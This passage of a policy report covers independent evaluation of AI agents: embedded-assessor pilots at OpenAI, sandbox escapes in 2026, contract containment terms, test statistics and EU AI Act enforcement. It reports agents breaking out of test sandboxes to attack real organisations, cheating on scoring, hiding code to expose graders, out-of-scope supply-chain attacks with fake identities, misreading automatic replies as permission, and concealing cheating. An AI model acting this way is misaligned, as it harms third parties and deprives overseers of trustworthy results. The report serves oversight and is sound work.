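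Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI listed four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
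| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | The first phase covers one large training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
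| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and correct training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning traces, many records of earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and how a refusal affected its conclusions. A second assessment, with broader access, should follow in early 2027.

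Apollo Research announced a larger team in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with six people to work at OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over whether Apollo can publish what may be its best leads.

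These pilots provide much more than ordinary product access, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

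Employees may also hesitate to talk to assessors for fear of losing their jobs. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including one who had been the technical contact for outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they might make other engineers more cautious.

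The first complaint about a pilot came within weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If this is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer most of its questions, but the report comes from a minor outlet and needs confirmation.

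So far Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to providing the promised access, but its first choice of evaluator has the more obvious commercial tie. Neither arrangement was designed for a regulator. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't mention sending them to any government. A public body that wants to rely on an embedded evaluation should get agreement before the work starts that it will receive the unredacted report and the list of refused requests.

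### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators normally run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems, but several sandboxes failed in 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. METR later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In August they reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Tom's Guide describes them as trying to cheat on the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

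Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that the agents it was testing were probably responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates that finding to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The company had set up the tests incorrectly, leaving environments that should have been sealed connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

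Government testers and contractors have had incidents too. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. At that rate, an evaluator who needed 150 attempts for a hacking test, as in the clinic example, would expect about a dozen runs with unsanctioned actions. Incidents involving Meta's and Google's models occurred in tests run by a contractor, Irregular, so a public buyer can't assume that a specialist firm will prevent them.

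Different organisations' counts of unsanctioned actions are hard to compare, because such an action may be anything from opening the wrong file to attacking a stranger's computer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

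### Containment terms in the contract

The published terms of the OpenAI pilots do more to protect the company's secrets from the evaluators than to protect outsiders from the agents. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and supplies the devices and infrastructure they work on. OpenAI's description of METR's work mentions agreed "safety arrangements" without defining them. Transluce's summary doesn't mention notifying victims, liability or insurance, though the full agreement may. The Commission's questions for January don't cover containment, although the list is not exhaustive.

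| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure workplace and devices, staff screening | In the published terms of the Transluce pilot |
| A route for settling disputes | In the published terms of the Transluce pilot |
| Network isolation and a check before each run | Proposal |
| Live monitoring and a power to stop the test | Proposal |
| Notice to victims within a fixed time | Proposal |
| Liability to the public buyer | In the Commission's standard service contracts |
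| Insurance for harm done by an agent under test | Proposal; the standard contracts require insurance only where the law already does |

A contract for testing agents should first require network isolation. The environment should have no route to the internet except the one connection needed to reach the model, and the agent shouldn't be able to use that connection for anything else. After the Hugging Face attack, it seems wise to isolate agents from one another as well, unless the test is about how they interact. Isolation makes tests less realistic, though. An agent that can't download software or open ordinary websites may fail for that reason alone, or work out that it is in a test. Evaluators can build copies of the websites it needs, and the buyer should budget for good ones.

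Anthropic's incidents are a good reason to check that the sandbox is closed before every run. The harness could try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and start the agent only if the attempt fails. Checking once, when the contractor builds the environment, isn't enough, because a later change in settings can open a connection. If one run in 1,000 starts with such a mistake, a contractor that makes 5,000 runs should expect five open sandboxes.

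People can't do all the live monitoring. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Software has to check for simple warning signs, such as an attempt to contact an outside address, and pause the run until a person has looked at it. The contract should let the evaluator, the developer and the public buyer each stop a test without first proving that something is wrong. It should also pay the contractor for stopped runs, because a contractor paid only for completed runs has a reason to delay stopping a test.

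If an agent escapes the test environment, any organisation it affects needs to know quickly. The contract could require the contractor to warn that organisation within 24 hours of finding evidence of the incident, even if the cause is still unclear, and to tell the buyer and developer at the same time. The affected organisation may have reporting duties of its own, since EU data protection law normally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities after learning of it. The contractor should also keep the logs, which the affected organisation will need to find out what the agent took or changed.

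Liability is harder to assign because a test can have three responsible parties. The public body may choose the task, the contractor may run the sandbox, and the developer may host the model. A sensible rule would put the cost on whoever controlled the safeguard that failed. The contractor would pay if it left a connection open, and the developer would pay if the agent escaped through the developer's servers. But the developer would have to agree to this rule separately.

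The Commission's standard service contracts typically limit a contractor's liability to the Commission to three times the value of the contract, except in cases such as gross negligence. For a €2 million contract like the cyber lot, the limit would be €6 million. It doesn't apply to claims from a hospital or company that the agent has damaged, but a small research non-profit could go bankrupt long before it had paid them. Insurance would help, although insurers have little experience of such accidents and may charge a high price or refuse to cover them. The public body might then have to cover the largest losses itself, or give the most dangerous tests to an organisation that can afford to pay for the damage.

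## Testing an agent and reporting the result

Once an evaluator has access to the agent and a closed environment to run it in, the evaluator has to decide exactly what claim the test should support. The claim should specify the model version, the safeguards, the target, the starting point and the amount of human help, which "the model is dangerous" does not. A specific enough claim would be "With its safeguards off, this version of the model can take over a small, undefended company network from a starting point inside it, without human help."

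In spring 2026, UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack a company network. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. The institute concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulation had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

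Failed tests need to be interpreted with the same care. Mythos Preview did not finish another simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial control systems. The model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result provides little evidence of its skill with industrial controls and does not show that factories are safe from it. To measure that skill, an evaluator would need some runs that start beyond the office computers.

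### Choosing tasks and building the environment

The evaluator takes its tasks from the risk model and then has to check that each one works. The simplest check is for a person to solve every task in the finished environment before any agent tries it. A task may be broken if all models fail at the same point, including models that solve harder tasks.

A fault can also make a task easier than the evaluator intended. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI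 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

A mistake in the router's settings gave the models an advantage that UK AISI had not intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Because of this mistake, which UK AISI disclosed, the result supports a narrower claim about an intruder who already has a foothold in the network. The institute plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

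UK AISI's score for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Counting that run as a failure would make little difference, changing the score from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12. But an evaluator that drops runs after seeing how they went could drop the ones whose results it dislikes. Evaluators should decide beforehand which faults justify dropping a run, and report how many runs they dropped.

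A simulation also differs from a real network, and the reader needs to know whether each difference raises or lowers the score. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. Both probably made the attack easier. Zero Energy also had none of the forgotten old machines that many companies have, which probably made the attack harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also noted that many real company networks may be less secure than this one.

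### Tools, computing budget and elicitation

The evaluator next decides which tools and instructions the agent gets and how much computing it may use. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If many runs reach the limit while the agent is still making progress, a higher limit would probably raise the score. If the agent keeps sending commands in the wrong format, the scaffold may be at fault.

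UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so its 3 successes in 10 runs probably understate what it can do with more tokens. UK AISI later found that raising the limits changes how capable agents appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Two correct reports on the same model may therefore give different results if they used different budgets.

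The choice of scaffold depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Using the same simple scaffold for every model allows a fair comparison. But a customer's agent may have better tools and memory, so a test of the product should use the scaffold the company sells. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received a guide to setting up the software for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it used its own standard scaffold to compare the model's rate of cheating with other models'. Running a sample of tasks on both scaffolds would show how much the choice affects the results.

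Unclear instructions can make it hard to tell whether an agent ignored the rules of a test or misunderstood them. In one UK AISI hacking test, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but the two lists left room for doubt about systems that were on neither. An evaluator can rewrite the rules more strictly and run the test again. If the agent still breaks them, it is less likely to have misunderstood.

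### The joint exercise of July 2025

Governments have tried together to find out which of these choices matter most. An international network of AI safety institutes published its third joint testing exercise in July 2025, after earlier ones in San Francisco and Paris. The exercise tested agents, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), identifies the models only by letters because the participants wanted to compare testing methods, not rank products.

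UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode, both public collections. Each model first tried every task ten times, for a total of 1,190 attempts per model, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of task collection affected the success rate more than anything else, and Cybench was much harder for both models. Neither changing the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. The tool result is not very surprising, because an agent can do much of the same work with either of the two main tools, which ran Python programs and system commands.

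Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. The researchers suspect that other settings were already limiting Model F's randomness. If so, a report that gives only the temperature omits other settings that affected the result.

When the teams doubled the token limit to 5 million, Model E's success rate on Cybench barely changed, even though the model had reached the old limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It had been using up its tokens on approaches that didn't work, and both models had made nearly all their gains before 1 million tokens. Reaching the limit is therefore a reason to try a higher one, but it doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

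The 2025 finding that 1 million tokens was enough is already out of date and shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Models E and F were weak at the harder puzzles, but less than a year later Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The experiment of raising the budget on failed tasks is therefore worth repeating for every new model.

The exercise also showed how unreliable a single attempt can be. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, as did Model E on 39 tasks. The uncertainty about average success fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be enough for an average over dozens of short tasks, but a single long attack such as The Last Ones needs many more, because there are no other tasks to average out chance variation.

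Singapore led a second part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages. Some requests were openly malicious, and others were harmless but involved a document with planted instructions. The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

Some of the failures in those figures involved no harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't work its tools. Tool failures occurred in around 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A single pass rate therefore mixes harmful behaviour with technical failure, and a more capable agent could score better just because it handles tools better. The report recommends separate rates for different kinds of task, which seems the minimum a regulator should ask for.

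Two other language models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked their verdicts. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the people. In one case they classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Automatic scoring is inexpensive, but the evaluator has to measure how often it is wrong.

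The network met again in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in 2026 to work on shared practice. As of late October 2026, UK AISI's list of posts included no fourth exercise of this kind, but it included a joint test with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open model. Because that test was of a particular product, its purpose was closer to a regulator's than the purpose of the 2025 exercise was.

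### How many runs are enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and reported that it finished 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the new one is better, even though its success rate looks twice as high as the first version's.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. Evaluators often use the Wilson formula when they have few runs. For an observed success rate p in n runs, with z equal to 1.96, the formula is:

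(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The two intervals overlap heavily. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the versions differ, but a direct comparison also finds no clear difference. If the two versions were equally good and nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. The evaluator would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

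UK AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. The newer version finished the previously unsolved Cooling Tower attack in 3 of 10 runs. Having two versions also confused outsiders. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found that some people had judged Mythos Preview by the weaker version's results. A report should therefore give the exact version as well as the product name.

Evaluators need far more runs to detect rare behaviour. The clinic test needed about 150 attempts because its threshold was 2%. By the same calculation, if an agent has a 1% chance per run of attacking a system it was told to leave alone, the evaluator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack (the chance of seeing none is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%).

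If a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n, at 95% confidence. For 100 runs, that is about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Running one task 299 times gives a lot of information about how an agent handles that task, but little about how it handles others. If an agent is careful with passwords but careless with email, more password tests won't reveal the problem with email. Some of the extra money should therefore go on different tasks. The joint exercise used a statistical method that treats attempts at the same task as related, instead of counting each one as independent evidence about hacking in general.

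### Reading the transcripts

A score can be badly misleading if nobody has read the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did during a run. UK AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task should not allow or the rules forbid. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried it in at least some runs. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the test software for the answer.

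Cheating can also reveal a broken task. UK AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own test systems. This set off a security alert, whereas the score alone would have shown only that the model failed.

Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the forbidden action. UK AISI therefore uses another model to search the transcripts for cheating, and people review the transcripts before the institute publishes a capability result. The searching model can miss cases, so its counts are minimums.

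Reviewers can't read every transcript closely, because a typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens. A sensible compromise is to read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers read 100 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, then by the shortcut above, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts may contain cheating.

Transcripts can also contain signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested. The model may mention a simulation or spend time working out who is running the test. UK AISI placed an agent in a closed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

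A model that recognises a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. In the joint exercise, an agent agreed to create a fake identity and submit an official application with it, while warning that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It may have agreed only because it believed nobody would be hurt. Testers can vary how realistic the environment is and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, though a clever agent may recognise every version as a test.

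In a September 2026 test by UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In such an attack, an attacker plants harmful code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. These attacks were outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra invented false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

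The 29.2% figure does not measure how often customers' agents would attack anyone. UK AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and it names the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission, and the test software automatically replied that it should use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. Explicitly denying permission might have lowered the rate. But when UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

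Readers also need to know the number of runs, because the percentages alone don't show how strong the evidence is. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, which don't overlap. With only 20 runs per model and similar rates, the intervals would overlap, and the evidence that the newer model was worse would be much weaker.

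### Scoring cheats, and what a time horizon means

The choice of scoring rule can change an evaluation's result more than twentyfold, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though an agent has either captured a file or not.

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon". If this is two hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not mean the agent can work for two hours without stopping. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fits a curve relating success to task length and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

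GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. For example, it hid code in a partial answer to reveal the secret checks that METR would use to mark its work. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
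| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (2 of 5) if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. Each rule involves a guess about what the agent would have done without cheating. Excluding the runs can bias the result, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, which are the most informative about a long horizon. METR lost all its data for several of these tasks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, which makes that estimate nearly useless for a decision.

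METR was right to publish all three figures and to call none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be correct, but a regulator would need to know that it rests partly on the developer's own evidence.

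METR also disclosed the access and publication terms. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that they changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

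Time horizons can still show change over time if the testing rules stay the same. UK AISI estimates them for hacking tasks at 80% reliability, which gives a shorter horizon than 50% reliability would because the model has to succeed more often. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. At the faster rate, the best models' horizon would grow to about 2.4 times its length in six months. A regulator therefore needs to know when the test took place, which may be long before the result was published.

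### How much testing is proportionate

More runs, more realistic environments and deeper access all improve an evaluation, but they also add to its cost. Under EU law, official measures must be proportionate to their aim. Staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, writing in a personal capacity, applied this principle to AI testing in a February 2026 paper in *Science*. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises the three legal steps as suitability, necessity and balancing.

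A test is suitable if it provides enough information about a particular risk. A quiz on computer security, for example, may not be suitable for finding out whether an agent can break into a network. A test is necessary if no other test would be about as informative while being less intrusive or using fewer resources. An evaluator who could learn the same thing from the public product would have no reason to demand the model's internal workings. Balancing means weighing the information a test provides against its burden, such as the computing, time and sensitive access it requires. One proposal is for researchers who develop tests to record both the information and the burden, so that others can compare them.

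The costs published for Zero Energy make it possible to work through an example. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in computing. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs of a test that costs the same:

| Runs | Computing cost | 95% interval for a 30% success rate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,680 | 11% to 60% | 49 points |
| 40 | $6,720 | 18% to 45% | 27 points |
| 160 | $26,880 | 23% to 38% | 14 points |

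The first 30 extra runs cost about $5,000 and narrow the interval by 22 percentage points, while the next 120 cost about $20,000 and narrow it by only another 13. The evaluator has to decide whether that extra precision could change anyone's decision. If the regulator would act on any success rate above 5%, ten runs with three successes are enough, because the whole interval lies above 5%. But ten runs are far too few to tell whether a new version is more dangerous than the last.

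UK AISI has released software that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. The evaluator should choose the stopping rule before seeing any results, because checking after every run and stopping when the result looks convenient can bias the estimate.

Whether testing is worth the burden also depends on how bad the harm would be. The 299 runs needed to look for behaviour with a 1% chance of occurring in each run would cost about $50,000 at the same price. If 50 could run at once, they would take roughly four days at 15.4 hours each. That burden seems small if the behaviour is an attack on strangers' computers, but far too large if it is an occasional rude email.

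The three steps organise the argument well but don't settle it, because the value of information has no agreed unit, and a company and a regulator will often disagree about how likely or serious a harm is. A company may also describe a cheaper test as equally informative when that test would miss the rare or unfamiliar failures that worry the regulator most. With the proposed records, both sides would at least have to argue about particular tests and costs.

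### A checklist for a usable report

A regulator should be able to reconstruct the evaluator's main choices from the report without having to ask. Some details, such as private tasks or a working attack, belong in a confidential annex, but the public version can still mention that they exist.

| The report should state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim the test was meant to check, and nearby claims it cannot support | A result from inside an undefended network says little about a defended one |
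| The exact model version, the test dates and which safeguards were on | Versions with the same name can differ greatly |
| The scaffold, tools, instructions and any automatic replies, and how they differ from the product's | Any of these can change what an agent does |
| Token and time limits, how many runs reached them, and what happened with a larger budget | A low score may reflect a small budget |
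| Who checked that the tasks were solvable, and any faults found later | Broken tasks can make a model look safer or more dangerous |
| The number of runs started, finished and left out, with reasons | Dropped runs can hide failures or successes |
| A separate score and interval for each kind of task | An average can mix harmful actions with technical failures |
| How the evaluator defined and searched for cheating, and the score under each reasonable rule | One scoring rule can hide a very different result |
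| Signs that the model recognised the test | Its behaviour in real use may differ |
| Who or what judged the runs, and how often people disagreed with automatic judges | Automatic judges may be too lenient |
| Access requested and refused, evidence supplied by the developer, who paid, and who could change or block the text | The reader can judge how independent the conclusions are |
| Where the regulator can inspect the transcripts | Someone else can check the interpretation |

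## How a test result enters a regulatory review in the European Union

A contractor that tests an agent for the Commission sends its report to the AI Office, but the law doesn't require any action in response. Only the Commission can demand a company's documents, obtain access to a model against the company's wishes, restrict the model or fine the company. A good report can influence each of these decisions, but the Commission could lose a court case if it relies on a careless one.

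The AI Act sets out the main steps in Articles 89 to 94 and Article 101. The Commission can skip some of them and can stop at any point.

| Step | What a contractor's report can do | What only the Commission can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | Draw attention to a model | Whether to look further |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Give the panel evidence, if the AI Office shares it | Whether to act on the alert |
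| Request for information (Article 91) | Suggest precise questions and a result to compare with the answers | What to demand, and by when |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Supply tests, a method and a first result | Whether to evaluate, what access to demand and which experts to appoint |
| Measures (Article 93) | Strengthen or weaken the case for a measure | Whether the provider must reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
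| Procedural rights (Article 94) | Give the provider specific evidence to answer | Whether the provider's answer is convincing |
| Fine (Article 101) | Serve as evidence of a breach | Whether there was a breach, and how much to fine |

### Monitoring, alerts and requests for information

Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Recital 164, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports a broad reading of this task, under which the Office can take "the necessary actions". Most contractors' reports will enter the regulatory review through this monitoring.

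Complaints also enter the regulatory review. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel for downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm that sells a booking agent to clinics could complain, for example, that the model's provider had not disclosed a known weakness to planted instructions. The general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so a patient or an outside researcher can't use it to make such a complaint. People who work for or with a model provider can use a separate whistleblower tool and stay anonymous. An evaluator inside an AI company could presumably use it if the company blocked a serious finding.

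The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. It can lead to an evaluation, but the Commission does not have to act on it.

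The panel could be a useful check on the AI Office, because it might still press for an investigation if officials set aside an alarming report. But the contractors' new tests are private to the Commission, and the panel can't send an alert about a result it hasn't seen. The Office should give the panel every report in which a model crosses a threshold, even when officials think the result is a mistake.

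Next, the Commission usually requests information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

A contractor's report can help the Office ask much more precise questions. A company can answer "How do you manage cyber risks?" with a long, reassuring reply. It will find it harder to evade a question about how often it tested its model against a small company network, which scaffold it used, and how often the model got in. If the company reports a success rate below 1% and the contractor has measured 8%, the Office has a specific contradiction to investigate.

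### Evaluation and access to the model

A contractor can test the public version of an agent without any legal step, but that test is not an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk under Article 93(1)(b) only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The contractor's earlier result gives the Commission a reason to open such an evaluation and helps it decide what to test.

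The European Commission says the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding access. If the contractor has misunderstood the product, the dialogue may make a demand unnecessary. Otherwise, the Commission can demand access, stating its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

The European Commission adopted the implementing rules for evaluations and proceedings on 20 July 2026, and they came into force on 10 August, eight days after its enforcement powers began. Under these rules, the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the computers that host it. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running, which might cover the "steering" that Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to use.

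The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. This matters because 150 attempts of 15 hours each would take about three months if the provider allowed only one at a time. The provider must make sure that technical limits, such as a refusal filter left on during a capability test, don't materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, in order to protect the test. It can't easily verify that the logging is off when the model runs on the provider's computers. It could run the model on its own computers instead, but it would then have to guard the model, which is one of the provider's most valuable secrets.

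If the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This could affect the Commission's own contractors, such as SecureBio, which licenses tests to several AI companies. The Commission would have to consider those licences before appointing SecureBio, even to evaluate a model from a company that isn't a client. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert under the rules.

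The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, since repeat work can make an expert dependent on the Commission. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert in response only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert fails the criteria.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Both statements can be true of a model that the company eventually sells,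 because the company's duties then include what it did during development. But a company could plausibly refuse access to a model that it has no plans to release, and a court might have to decide whether the refusal was lawful.

### Measures, the right to reply and fines

After an evaluation, the European Commission can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also ask the provider to comply with the Act's general duties for model providers, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores any of these demands, although the law calls them "requests".

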